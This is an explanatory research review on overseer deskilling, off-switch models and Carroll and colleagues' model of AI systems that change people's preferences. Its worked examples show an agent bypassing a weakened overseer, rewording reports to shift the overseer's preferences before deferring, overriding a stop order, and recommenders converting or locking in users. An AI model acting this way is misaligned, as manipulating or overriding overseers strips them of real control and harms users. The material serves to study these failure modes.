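- Other measures did not fall significantly, which Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, describe as difficult to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it sounds. The average number of adenomas per procedure fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the main measure, and narrowly missed significance. The number of advanced adenomas did not change, but these were rare.

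A newer study found no deskilling. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI software. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 per cent of procedures before using the software and in 27.2 per cent after they stopped using it. For less experienced doctors the figures were 31.9 and 36.3 per cent, but the increase almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor had performed each procedure.

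The Norwegian result doesn't refute the Polish one. For experienced doctors, its estimate is compatible with anything from a 24 per cent fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12 per cent rise. The software had not improved their detection, so they may never have relied on it much. The two teams also used different software and different measures. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that confirming the effect would take more research.

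Even if the Polish decline is real, it may not be a loss of skill. The paper reporting it suggests that constant exposure to AI can make doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. A lapse of attention could appear within days and disappear as quickly, whereas the models describe slow forgetting. Park and colleagues use the study to set a forgetting rate of 2 per cent a week, attributing the whole decline to forgetting. A single before-and-after comparison can't test that assumption, because some forgetting rate will fit any decline it shows.

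Evidence from other fields is mixed. Margondai and colleagues cite research finding that automation left airline pilots' manual control largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. An overseer depends on these abilities. But they also cite reviews of classroom studies in which using calculators improved students' mathematical skills.

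### Deference to a declining overseer

These models leave out the off switch, but the running example can connect them to it. In an illustration devised for this reference, the agent starts giving the overseer ready-made assessments, and the overseer's own judgement gets worse. The error rate e starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.05 each period. As before, waiting is worth 6 − 10e and acting at once is worth 2.

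| Period | Error rate e | Value of waiting | Value of acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 5.0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 4.0 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 7 | 0.40 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 1.5 | 2 |

Deferring is better for the agent only through period 6. In period 7 the overseer's error rate reaches the threshold of 0.4, and from period 8 the agent does better to bypass the overseer. This happens without the agent deceiving anyone or touching the off switch. In every period it makes the best choice given the overseer's competence at the time, but its help makes the overseer less competent.

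Keeping e at 0.1 would make waiting worth 5 in every period, which is 3 more than the agent gets by acting alone once the overseer has become useless. A far-sighted agent would count this gain, but an agent that considers only the current period ignores it because it takes today's e as given.

Suppose the agent can keep e at 0.1 by having the overseer assess some cases unaided, which reduces its payoff by 1 a period. The agent then gets a net 4 a period from the overseer's judgement. Over the first three periods, it gets 12 with this practice and 13.5 without it. The totals are equal after five periods, and after ten they are 40 with the practice and 30.5 without it. The practice therefore benefits only an agent that looks more than five periods ahead.

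Even an agent with an unlimited horizon would let the overseer decline if the practice lowered the agent's payoff by 3 or more a period, much as Gan and Gan's organisation lets its best checker decline.

The illustration also assumes that the overseer gets worse at approving good actions and at stopping bad ones to the same degree, but real decline may be uneven. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people who face repeated permission requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. An overseer in this state mostly errs by letting bad actions through. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also warn of a feedback loop, since developers may train later systems on people's responses.

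Suppose the overseer in the running example stops bad actions at the rates in Gan and Gan's table and stops 5 per cent of good actions, the false-alarm rate in their model. With the best checker, waiting is worth 5.67 while the checker works and 2.56 when it first fails. That is still more than 2, so the agent keeps deferring to someone who stops only about one bad action in five, much as it would defer to the careless overseer who approves everything. With the least informative checker, waiting is worth 5.17 while the checker works and 4.70 when it fails.

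An agent's reason to keep its overseer competent also depends on how unsure it is that its own actions are good. An agent that is 95 per cent sure already does better by bypassing an overseer with an e of 0.1, so it has no reason to preserve that overseer's skill. Only people who suspect that the 95 per cent figure is wrong would want the overseer to keep practising.

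## Preferences as part of the state

An overseer who has lost skill still wants what they wanted before, but an agent can also change what the overseer wants. The overseer may then know all the facts and sincerely approve an action they would have refused a month earlier, so there may be no mistake to correct. The models so far can't describe this, because in them the agent's actions never change the overseer's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Micah Carroll and four colleagues, removes that restriction with a model called the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP).

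### One step of the model

A DR-MDP keeps the set of states, S, and the set of actions, A, of an ordinary Markov decision process. Its other three components allow for a person who changes:

- Θ, the set of reward parameters the person can have
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of each next state and next reward parameter together
- R_θ(s, a, s′), a family of reward functions, one for each θ in Θ

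At each step, the world is in state s and the person has reward parameter θ. The agent takes an action a, and the transition function T determines the next state s′ and the next parameter θ′. Both can depend on a, so whoever chooses the agent's policy also partly chooses how the person's preferences develop. The drone-racing coach similarly influenced its learners' skill, but everyone agreed that more skill was better. Here, each θ has its own reward function, and two of these functions can give the same step opposite scores.

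Carroll and colleagues use θ for anything in a person's mind that affects how they evaluate what the agent does, including beliefs and emotions. They treat a person's reward function as whatever the best available method of learning preferences would produce if applied to that person now. Such methods also pick up moods and biases. Someone who has just eaten breakfast and doesn't want another has hardly changed their preferences, but a method that can't distinguish fullness from a change in preferences will record a change. An agent can also change θ without manipulating its overseer, for example by truthfully warning them of a fault and so changing what they believe.

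### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The paper's main example has a single state of the world and two actions. An AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer at the next step, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Bob's evaluations of the two actions depend on which state of mind he is in:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
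| Natural Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | +100 |

Each row also covers times when Bob is in the other state of mind. Natural Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories even if he someday comes to believe them, and influenced Bob wants to keep seeing them even if he stops believing. If Bob starts in his natural state, two simple policies earn these totals over three steps:

| Evaluation used | Never show | Always show |
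|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob's, at every step | 30 | −300 |
| Influenced Bob's, at every step | −300 | 300 |
| Bob's own at the time | 30 | 100 |

Natural Bob and influenced Bob disagree about which policy is best. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal for every reward function the person could come to have. An ordinary Markov decision process has only one reward function, so it can't be normatively ambiguous.

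The last row follows the real-time reward objective, which scores each step by the person's reward function at that step:

U_RT = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time implicitly pursue this objective, because users click according to their preferences at that moment.

Under real-time reward, the first act of influence gives −100 and each later one gives 100. Always showing Bob conspiracy theories for H steps therefore gives a total of 100(H − 1) − 100, while doing nothing gives 10H. Doing nothing gives more reward over one step (10 versus −100) and two steps (20 versus 0), but influence gives more over three steps (100 versus 30) or longer. Natural Bob's objection counts only once because he no longer does the evaluating after the first step.

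Changing the −100 to −1,000, in case Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, would only delay the net gain from influence until the thirteenth step. A critic could instead let the penalty grow with the horizon so that influence never produces a net gain. Carroll and colleagues answer that influenced Bob could then raise his own numbers in response, and the two versions of Bob would keep raising their numbers forever. Real-time reward, like policy regret, assumes that both versions of the person can be measured on one scale, which philosophers and economists dispute.

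Another of the paper's examples shows that real-time reward can favour influence even when every version of the person opposes it. The person initially values inaction at 5 and influence at 0. After being influenced, they value inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both versions prefer inaction by 5 points, but over three steps constant inaction earns 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, while influencing twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. A user who scores everything 20 points higher after being flattered would fit these numbers. One could defend the influence on the grounds that the person is better off at 20 than at 5, but this assumes that both versions use the same scale, which ratings alone can't establish.

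### Deferring to an overseer one has changed

An agent with this objective could pass the off-switch test. Suppose the overseer in the running example values an action at −10 and stops it every time. The agent can spend one round wording its routine reports, which need no approval, so that the overseer comes to favour the action. The overseer would value that round at −25 by their current preferences, but afterwards they value the action at +10 each time.

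If the agent leaves the overseer alone, the overseer blocks the action in every round and the total is 0. If the agent changes the overseer first, the total over H rounds is −25 + 10(H − 1), which is positive when H is at least 4. In every round after the change, the agent proposes the action, waits, and would obey a "no". The overseer is rational and well informed, so the off-switch theorem applies and waiting is optimal in each of those rounds, but by then the agent has already changed the overseer.

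### Why a larger state does not settle the matter

The person's preference parameter θ could be made part of the state, with one reward function that takes both s and θ as inputs. But if the parameter changes from θₜ to θₜ₊₁ during a step, someone still has to decide whether to evaluate the step using θₜ, θₜ₊₁, or the preferences of some other version of the person. The usual choice is θₜ, which gives the real-time reward objective again, and adding θ to the state does not justify that choice.

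Carroll and colleagues also prove that a designer can turn a DR-MDP into an ordinary Markov decision process for any objective that scores whole histories. The new state records everything that has happened so far. The reward is zero at every step except the last, where it equals the objective's score for the entire history. An ordinary process can therefore implement any choice of which θ should count, but the designer still has to make that choice. The paper compares eight objectives, including real-time reward.

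### What counts as influence

Carroll and colleagues judge an agent's effect on a person against an inaction policy, π_noop, which does nothing at every step, and build three definitions on it:

- The **natural reward evolution** is the probability distribution over sequences of reward parameters, θ₀ to θ_{H−1}, under the inaction policy.
- A policy **influences** the person's reward function if it produces a different distribution from the natural one.
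- An objective creates an **influence incentive** if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person's reward function.

In the conspiracy example, real-time reward creates an influence incentive when the horizon is three steps or more, but not when it is one or two.

These definitions count some things as influence that people might not ordinarily call influence. If a user would have tired of a service on their own, a system that keeps them keen influences them, even though their preferences stay the same. An agent can also influence people without aiming to. If an objective rewards only random behaviour, and that behaviour happens to shift people's tastes, Carroll and colleagues say the objective creates an influence incentive. Earlier definitions based on causal diagrams would treat the shift as a side effect. They chose the broader definition because side effects on people aren't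 reliably harmless.

The definition is narrow in another respect. An objective that assigns equal value to influencing a person and leaving them alone creates no influence incentive, because at least one of its optimal policies leaves them alone. An agent with that objective might still influence them.

### The same numbers with a happier story

Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which energises her, or leave her alone. While tired, she values a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once energised, she values a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired.

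Diana's case has the same numbers as Bob's, so maximizing real-time reward favors nudging her for the same reason that it favors converting him. Many people would welcome the nudges, though Carroll and colleagues note that they could still be paternalistic. Any rule based only on the mathematical structure has to treat the two cases alike, so it can't both protect Bob and help Diana.

One objection is that the model leaves out facts that matter, such as that Bob's new beliefs are false. Carroll and colleagues accept that the description is incomplete, but they doubt that designers could collect everything relevant, and they expect that reward-learning methods could return much the same numbers for both people. This is plausible for a system that learns only from ratings, and it is a reason to look at how a preference changed as well as how satisfied the person was afterwards. Kanwal and Tran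 (2026) point out in *Constructive Alignment* that public health workers already do this with smoking, treating the preference for cigarettes as a legitimate thing to change because addiction and misinformation shape it.

### Why long horizons favour influence

In Bob's case, influence soon yields a net gain in reward because the later rewards are large. Theorem 1 of the DR-MDP paper shows that a much smaller advantage is enough to make influence worthwhile if the agent plans far enough ahead. The theorem covers a finite, deterministic model with two reward parameters, the initial θ_A and the influenced θ_B. The agent can bring about θ_B only by taking a particular action in a state it can reach, and the change is permanent.

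Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step that policy π earns in the long run, starting from s and θ. Let s₀ be the starting state and s_B the state just after the influence. The theorem's condition is that some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, s_B, θ_B) − max r̄(π′, s₀, θ_A) > ε

where ε is a positive number and the maximum is over all policies π′ that never influence the person. If the condition holds, real-time reward creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon. In words, if the influenced person can give higher scores on average than the uninfluenced person ever would, an agent that looks far enough ahead will influence them.

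This is because the agent gives up reward once to influence the person but gains from the influence at every later step. Reaching the right state and making the change loses a fixed amount of reward. A policy that never influences the person may earn high rewards early on, but in a finite model without randomness, its total reward can exceed what its long-run average would give by at most a fixed amount. The advantage of influence grows by more than ε per step on average, so it eventually exceeds the two amounts combined.

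Suppose Bob's conversion were permanent and each later conspiracy theory earned only 11 points, compared with 10 for leaving him alone. Influencing him would put the system 110 points behind at the first step, where it would get −100 instead of +10, and each later step would recover 1 point. The two policies would tie at step 111, and influencing Bob would give the higher total from step 112, which is less than four months at one recommendation a day.

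The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the original example, because Bob returns to his natural state whenever the system does nothing, but the same comparison of averages explains the result. The theorem also assumes that the agent doesn't discount future rewards. If each step counted for a fraction γ of the one before, the later gains of 1 point per step would add up to γ/(1 − γ), which exceeds 110 only if γ is above about 0.991. An agent with a lower γ would leave Bob alone in this variant.

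### What a shorter horizon does

Some researchers have argued for short horizons, which the theorem might seem to support. Others have found influence incentives in systems that plan only one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these findings by separating three effects of the horizon.

One effect of the training horizon is that it limits how the agent can influence people. If changing a person takes ten steps, an agent trained over five can't discover how to do it. Lengthening the horizon makes new kinds of influence possible without removing any.

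The horizon also affects whether influencing a person is worthwhile for the agent. The agent gives up reward while it influences them, and over a short horizon it may not have time to recover the loss. This is why converting Bob isn't worthwhile with a two-step horizon.

The remaining effect is in the opposite direction, because a longer horizon can include costs that fall outside a short one. The paper's example is clickbait, which initially gets more engagement than an honest article but leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a trusting user values clickbait at 8 and an honest article at 5. After clickbait, the user is disillusioned and values an honest article at 1 and more clickbait at 0, but one honest article restores their trust.

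A system that plans one step ahead serves clickbait to a trusting user, because clickbait earns 8 and an article earns 5. It then has to serve an article that earns only 1, which restores trust, and the cycle repeats. It averages 4.5 per step, less than the 5 it would earn from honest articles alone. A system that plans two steps ahead and replans after every step never serves clickbait. Starting with clickbait would earn at most 8 + 1 = 9, while starting with an article can earn 5 + 8 = 13, so each time it replans, it postpones the clickbait again. If there is a definite last step, however, the system serves clickbait there, because the loss of trust can't reduce any later reward.

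All three effects can occur in one case. In an example from the paper's appendix, doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step. Changing the person takes two steps with a reward of −10 each, after which the rewards are 9, 8, 7 and so on.

| Horizon in steps | Total with influence | Total without |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 16 | 15 | 16 |

The influence is impossible with a horizon of one step, possible but not worthwhile with two to five, optimal with six to fifteen, and suboptimal with sixteen or more. Carroll and colleagues also construct a contrived case in which influence is optimal for every odd horizon and suboptimal for every even one.

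Designers therefore can't remove all influence incentives just by choosing the right horizon. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that this worked. But a longer horizon might also let a recommender learn to form addictive habits in users, which takes many steps. Whether current recommenders learn such strategies is still an open empirical question. *MONA* (2025), which proposes short-horizon training for safety, likewise describes the horizon as a trade-off between safety and performance and offers no guarantee.

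Chatbots may have a version of the clickbait problem. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimised for people's well-being, argues that developers train chatbots on judgements of which response is better within a single session. These judgements favour agreement and validation, even when that works against the user's longer-term interests. As with clickbait, the harm appears after the period that the training data covers.

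It can also be hard to tell how long a system's horizon is. In 2016 YouTube's recommender chose one video at a time, which looks like planning a single step ahead, but it chose the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that if engineers keep retraining such a system on data from its own choices, each round works like a step of ordinary reinforcement learning. If the predictions are accurate enough and the environment is stable, the system ends up with the policy that maximises watch time over the session, so its effective horizon is the period its predictions cover. Real recommenders meet these conditions only roughly, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

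### What the model takes as given

Carroll and colleagues assume that the agent's designers know every reward function a person might come to have and how the agent's actions lead from one to another. They argue that this assumption strengthens their case, since even perfect knowledge doesn't settle which θ should count. But it also limits how the model can be used, because even noticing that a preference has changed is difficult.

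For *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) surveyed 160 people over 13 weeks about preferences that a planned event in their lives might affect. After 17.5 per cent of the events, at least two of the six related ratings had moved by three points or more on a seven-point scale, though some of these shifts may have had nothing to do with the event. The researchers then tested 25 language models on six-month conversation histories of simulated users, who mentioned a life event but not the new preference that came with it. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, chose the response that fitted the user's current preferences 52.8 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 20 per cent. When the models were wrong about a changed preference, they picked the outdated one more often than chance would predict. The scores would be higher on an unfiltered set, because the researchers kept only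 questions that five models had failed without the history. The models only had to track changes caused by events in users' lives, but designers applying a DR-MDP would also have to predict how users would change in response to each action the system might take.

Another assumption is that "doing nothing" has a clear meaning. A recommender has to show posts in some order, and any order may affect the reader. For the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues take the default to be what a site that ranks posts by upvotes would show, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary. The meaning is also unclear for an AI assistant that has worked with an overseer for years. Under its inaction policy, the assistant would never have helped the overseer, who may then have been very different from the one it would leave behind by stopping today.

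Finally, the reward functions in a DR-MDP evaluate actions and states of the world, not the change from one θ to another. Natural Bob's −100 could mean that he dislikes conspiracy theories, or that he would dislike becoming someone who believes them. If he would gladly read one out of curiosity as long as he stayed a sceptic, the model cannot express that directly. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions evaluate such changes explicitly. Kanwal and Tran go further and propose regulating how a person's preferences change over time, requiring among other things that the person endorse the changes on reflection. But a person's views on how they are willing to change are also part of θ, so an agent that can change the rest of θ may be able to change them too.

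## Which of a changing person's preferences should count

A user asks an AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. Carroll and colleagues begin their paper with a case like this because the assistant can't honour both requests. Real-time reward, which scores each step by the person's preferences at that step, favours the fast food request, but it also favours converting Bob. The paper compares it with seven other objectives.

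In the table, r(θ, t) is the score that a person with reward parameter θ gives to step t, and H is the number of steps.

| Objective | What the agent maximises | Motive |
|---|---|---|
| Final reward | Σ r(θ_H, t) | People judge best in hindsight |
| Initial reward | Σ r(θ₀, t) | Later preferences don't affect the score, so the agent should have no reason to change them |
| Natural-shift reward | Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ under π_noop) · r(θ, t) | People should be free to change as they would have without the agent |
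| Constrained real-time reward | Σ r(θₜ, t), using only policies that leave the natural reward evolution as it is | Real-time reward is acceptable once influence is impossible |
| Myopic reward | r(θₜ, t) for the current step alone | An agent that ignores the future can't plan to exploit a changed person |
| Privileged reward | Σ r(θ*, t) for one chosen θ* | One version of the person has the right preferences |
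| ParetoUD | Any efficient policy with V_θ(π) ≥ V_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ | No version of the person should be worse off because the agent exists |

V_θ(π) is the total that a person with parameter θ expects to give to policy π.

### The last self and the first

Under final reward, the person at the end scores everything that happened. Judgements made in hindsight are often better, but here the agent can choose which version of the person makes them. If the system converts Bob in a single step, influenced Bob scores that step at +100, while natural Bob would have scored inaction at +10. Real-time reward favoured conversion only over three or more steps, but final reward favours it even over one.

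Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance between final reward and the usual way of training language models on human ratings. Raters judge a response after reading all of it, so it can score higher by flattering or misleading them along the way. The training resembles final reward if each word counts as a step, but myopic reward if each whole response does.

Initial reward looks safer, because the agent can't raise its score by changing the preferences used for scoring. But it can still have a reason to change the person. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, but an AI assistant could motivate him. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life.

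Ambitious Derek wants the poet's life, so an assistant that serves his initial preferences gets him writing and keeps him at it, even though he comes to rate every step at −10. The assistant gains nothing from his new aversion, which is a side effect of the life he used to want. Carroll and colleagues note that the later unhappiness in such examples can be arbitrarily large.

Final reward gives an even stranger result for Derek. The optimal policy encourages him at every step except the last, when it leaves him alone. His ambition then returns, and because he is ambitious again, he approves of all the time he spent hating poetry.

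In another of the paper's examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, a shortfall he scores at −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The assistant can raise his target to three by making him anxious about dehydration, and he will then drink two. The original Charlie would score two units at 0, so frightening him is the better choice under initial reward. The anxious Charlie scores the same two units at −5, because he is missing his new target and worrying about it.

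### Lock-in

Initial reward can also stop people from changing when they otherwise would. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the optimal policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he somehow returns to his natural state and asks the system to stop, it will ignore the request and convert him again. Carroll and colleagues use the term "reward lock-in" for cases where a system unnaturally keeps a person in one state of mind. They adapt it from "value lock-in", which usually refers to whole societies.

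Relearning the person's preferences from time to time may not help, because once the system has locked Bob in, he will sincerely ask for more of the same.

A robot can lock in a person's preferences without persuasion, by keeping them from experiences that would change those preferences. In a version of the cooking game Overcooked, a person and a robot earn points for finished dishes, and the person also enjoys some jobs more than others. Doing a job makes them like it more. If they start out caring only about delivering plates, putting a single onion in a pot will shift their enjoyment halfway towards onions, and they may then spend less time on plates. A robot that serves their initial preferences therefore has a reason to block their way to the onions, even when using one would raise the score.

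With real-time reward, the same robot has a reason to block the plates instead. A dish needs three onions but only one plate, so someone who likes handling onions has more to enjoy. In both cases, the robot changes the person's preferences by standing in a doorway.

### Preferences the agent has not touched

Natural-shift reward is meant to avoid lock-in. It scores each step by the preferences the person would have had by then if the agent had done nothing, so a user who would have outgrown a taste anyway can still outgrow it. But Derek would have stayed ambitious if left alone, so this objective also turns him into an unhappy poet. Diana would have stayed tired on the couch, so her trainer never nudges her. How a person would develop unassisted is an odd standard for a tutor or a therapist, since people go to them to do better than that. It could also be a bad standard, because if a user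 was drifting into conspiracy theories on their own, the system would serve the preferences they would have as a believer.

Constrained real-time reward forbids the agent from changing how the person's preferences develop. This protects both Bob and Derek, but in most of the paper's examples the only policy it allows is doing nothing. Since beliefs are part of θ, even a truthful warning could violate the constraint.

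Maximizing myopic reward fails in the clickbait example because the harm comes one step after the gain. It also never helps Bob recover once he has been converted to conspiracy theories, since at each moment he wants another one.

### Choosing one self or consulting them all

A designer who is sure which version of a person is right can use privileged reward and score everything by that version's preferences. The chosen θ* may be a state the person could never reach. One such ideal is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which looks to what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster". An older one is the philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer, who would have to be omniscient. Nobody can ask these idealized people what they want, so in practice someone has to guess. Even if θ* is correct, the person may never come to share it. For example, when ambitious Derek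 is the privileged self, the assistant still makes him miserable.

Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, which avoids choosing between the preferences of different versions of a person. UD stands for "unambiguous desirability", which requires that every version of the person the agent could bring about rates the policy at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that pass, the agent picks one that it can't improve for any version without making it worse for another. Each version compares policies only by its own scores, so the method doesn't require a common scale.

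ParetoUD works well when the selves agree on something. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is best, but they and the present Taylor all think that staying stuck is worst, so ParetoUD lets the assistant encourage either career. In Bob's and Diana's cases, one self objects to anything the assistant might do, so the assistant does nothing.

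The paper's results for five objectives, with each person starting in their original state, are:

| Objective | Bob | Diana | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time, three steps or more | Convert him | Nudge her | Leave him alone |
| Final | Convert him | Nudge her | Encourage him until the last step |
| Initial | Leave him alone | Leave her alone | Encourage him |
| Natural-shift | Leave him alone | Leave her alone | Encourage him |
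| ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave her alone | Leave him alone |

Many people would want the system to leave Bob and Derek alone but nudge Diana. No row gives this result, because Bob's case and Diana's have identical numbers. Privileged reward could produce it, but only if someone chose the privileged self separately for each case.

ParetoUD has two weaknesses besides its caution. First, every reachable version of the person has a veto, including versions that only manipulation could produce, so a fanatical version that will never exist can block a policy the actual person would welcome. Second, frightening Charlie still passes the ParetoUD test. Every version of Charlie would rather drink two units than one, and each version's anxiety lowers its scores for both policies equally, so making him anxious doesn't affect the comparison. The reward functions score how much he drinks, but none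 of them scores his change from calm to worried.

### What the choice does to the off switch

The following example, made for this report, applies two of these objectives to shutdown. As before, the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and the overseer knows which. Suppose the agent can first persuade an overseer who dislikes the action to value it at +10. The overseer will then always approve it.

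| Agent's move | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Wait without persuading | 6 | 6 |
| Persuade, then wait | 10 | 2 |

Persuasion makes every approved action worth +10 when judged by the overseer's current preferences. Judged by their initial preferences, the action is still bad 40 per cent of the time, so persuasion is worth only 2, the same as acting without asking. An agent that serves initial preferences therefore does not try to change the overseer's mind.

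But overseers also change their minds without any prompting from the agent. Suppose the overseer valued the action at +10 when the agent learned their preferences, but now values it at −10 and orders the agent to stop.

| Agent's move | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | 0 | 0 |
| Carry on | −10 | +10 |

The agent that refrained from persuading the overseer now overrides them. Unlike Carey's faulty agent, which had a false belief about what the human wanted, this agent may know exactly what the overseer wants now and why. But its objective gives those wants no weight, so neither evidence nor a more competent overseer would make it defer.

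Natural-shift reward addresses both problems, since it gives persuasion a value of 2 and counts a change that would have happened without the agent, but it can also discount objections based on true information from the agent. Suppose the overseer turns against the action because the agent truthfully reported that it would delete the backups. Without the agent, they would never have found out and would still value the action at +10. The natural-shift agent therefore overrides an objection that its own report caused, and it had no reason to make the report. A designer could respond by separating beliefs from preferences and scoring every step as the person would if their beliefs were correct. Carroll and colleagues mention this option but expect the separation to be very difficult in practice.

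ParetoUD instead fails by being too cautious. If the agent could talk the overseer into either valuation, some reachable version of the overseer always dislikes the action, so the agent does nothing and gives up the 6 it could have gained by asking.

The user who wanted to eat better is a problem for any simple rule that favors the current self, because she asked the assistant to resist her later requests. People often ask others to hold them to a plan in this way. Carroll and colleagues observe that an AI assistant could do this better than a person, "assuming the person cannot switch it off". Losing the ability to switch off the assistant would be a lot to give up for a better diet. Instead, the assistant could refuse to order the food but still shut down when she tells it to, and she could then order the food herself.

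### Deciding for a self that will change

Philosophers have disagreed for decades about how people should answer this question in their own lives, and Carroll and colleagues review several answers. Parfit described a present-aim theory, on which a rational person acts on their current aims, and a self-interest theory, on which they do what will be best for them in the long run even if they don't currently want it. Initial reward is close to the present-aim theory. Parfit also doubted that anyone could assess a life from no particular time, because every assessment is made at some moment within it.

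Krister Bykvist thinks someone choosing between two futures should consider who they would become in each and how that person would evaluate their life, rather than letting their preferences at any single moment decide. This is sensible advice for someone considering parenthood, but it relies on the future self's judgement, which Carroll and colleagues consider questionable if an AI system has shaped that self. For example, Bob is content as a conspiracy theorist, so under Bykvist's test his contentment would count in favour of turning him into one.

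In her work on transformative experience, L. A. Paul argues that decisions that change the self have no rational basis, because the choice changes the preferences that would have to justify it.

Richard Pettigrew is more hopeful, and proposes that people choose by a weighted average of their different selves' utilities. In Bob's case, the answer depends entirely on the weights. Let w be the weight on influenced Bob and 1 − w the weight on natural Bob. Showing a conspiracy theory is worth −100(1 − w) + 100w per step, and doing nothing is worth 10(1 − w) − 100w. Converting Bob has the higher value when w exceeds 11/31, or about 0.35, so equal weights would favor converting him. Someone could give less weight to a self produced by manipulation, but they would first need to know what counts as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues add that a person who reconsiders the weights at every decision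 may end up with an inconsistent plan.

The same philosophers have also asked when an institution may nudge people towards a choice, a situation closer to that of an AI system. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. Influenced Bob would judge that it did, so this test would permit influencing him. Pettigrew requires approval both before and after the nudge, which protects Bob, and ParetoUD extends this idea to policies with many steps.

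Pettigrew's condition might treat Diana better than ParetoUD does, because it concerns people's overall judgement, which can take into account how they will feel at other times. A tired Diana who hates the nudge might still agree, all things considered, that her trainer should give it. A learned reward function that records only her irritation would leave out that agreement.

### Telling a legitimate change from an illegitimate one

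These positions treat a changed preference differently because they differ on how much authority the new self deserves. Nora Ammann calls the underlying difficulty the problem of legitimate value change. Carroll and colleagues cite her work to show how hard it is to specify which influence is acceptable, and ParetoUD is their attempt to avoid having to specify it.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, gives working criteria for deciding whether an AI system distorted a user's value judgements. A change of position doesn't count as distortion if the user reflected on the system's perspective, integrated it thoughtfully and feels that the new view is authentically theirs. It also doesn't count if the system corrected a factual misunderstanding and the user's values adjusted naturally, or if the system helped the user put into words a value they already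 held.

These criteria depend mainly on how the change came about, which the formal objectives leave out, and they would probably treat Bob and Diana differently. But users judge whether a view feels like their own after they have changed, and a sufficiently skilful manipulator would produce that feeling too.

Some apparent changes in a person's preferences are just noise. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each person took part in three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and six of the 60 comparisons were repeated. On average, people changed their answer to the same comparison between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the comparison was difficult. Some participants seemed to consider fewer factors in later sessions. Others' answers varied in ways that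 looked random and might have come from tiredness or inattention.

Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow a considered change of mind but ignore noise, and that choices alone give little evidence of which has occurred. An agent has this problem whenever an overseer who said "go" last week says "stop" today. The reversal could be a slip, which the off-switch models would count towards e, or a new preference. An agent that treats every reversal as a slip will behave as if it served the overseer's initial preferences, even if its designers intended otherwise.

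### Limiting influence instead of forbidding it

Kanwal and Tran start from the view that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, and that this influence is not always bad. Their proposal, Constructive Alignment, sets limits on it. They sketch the framework but provide no algorithm or experiment.

The model's state has three parts: the world, the person's preferences and the person's beliefs. Preferences have four layers, from short-term wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values. The state changes through the AI system's actions and through the "interaction structure", meaning how the interface frames options and asks for input. Designers and institutions control the interaction structure, so the model can separate their influence from that of the system's own policy.

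The system maximises an estimate of the person's well-being, but it may use only policies that satisfy certain constraints:

- **Inner coherence.** Conflict between the layers, added up over time, must stay below a tolerance.
- **Reflective endorsement.** The person at the end must not regret what happened by more than a tolerance.
- **Bounded influence.** The person's expected preferences must stay within a set distance of what they would have been under a baseline policy. The distances, added up over time, must also stay within a budget, B.
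- **Epistemic integrity.** Factual errors in the beliefs that shape preferences must not be expected to grow.

A further principle, which has no formula yet, is that the system should keep people's options open when it is unsure what they want.

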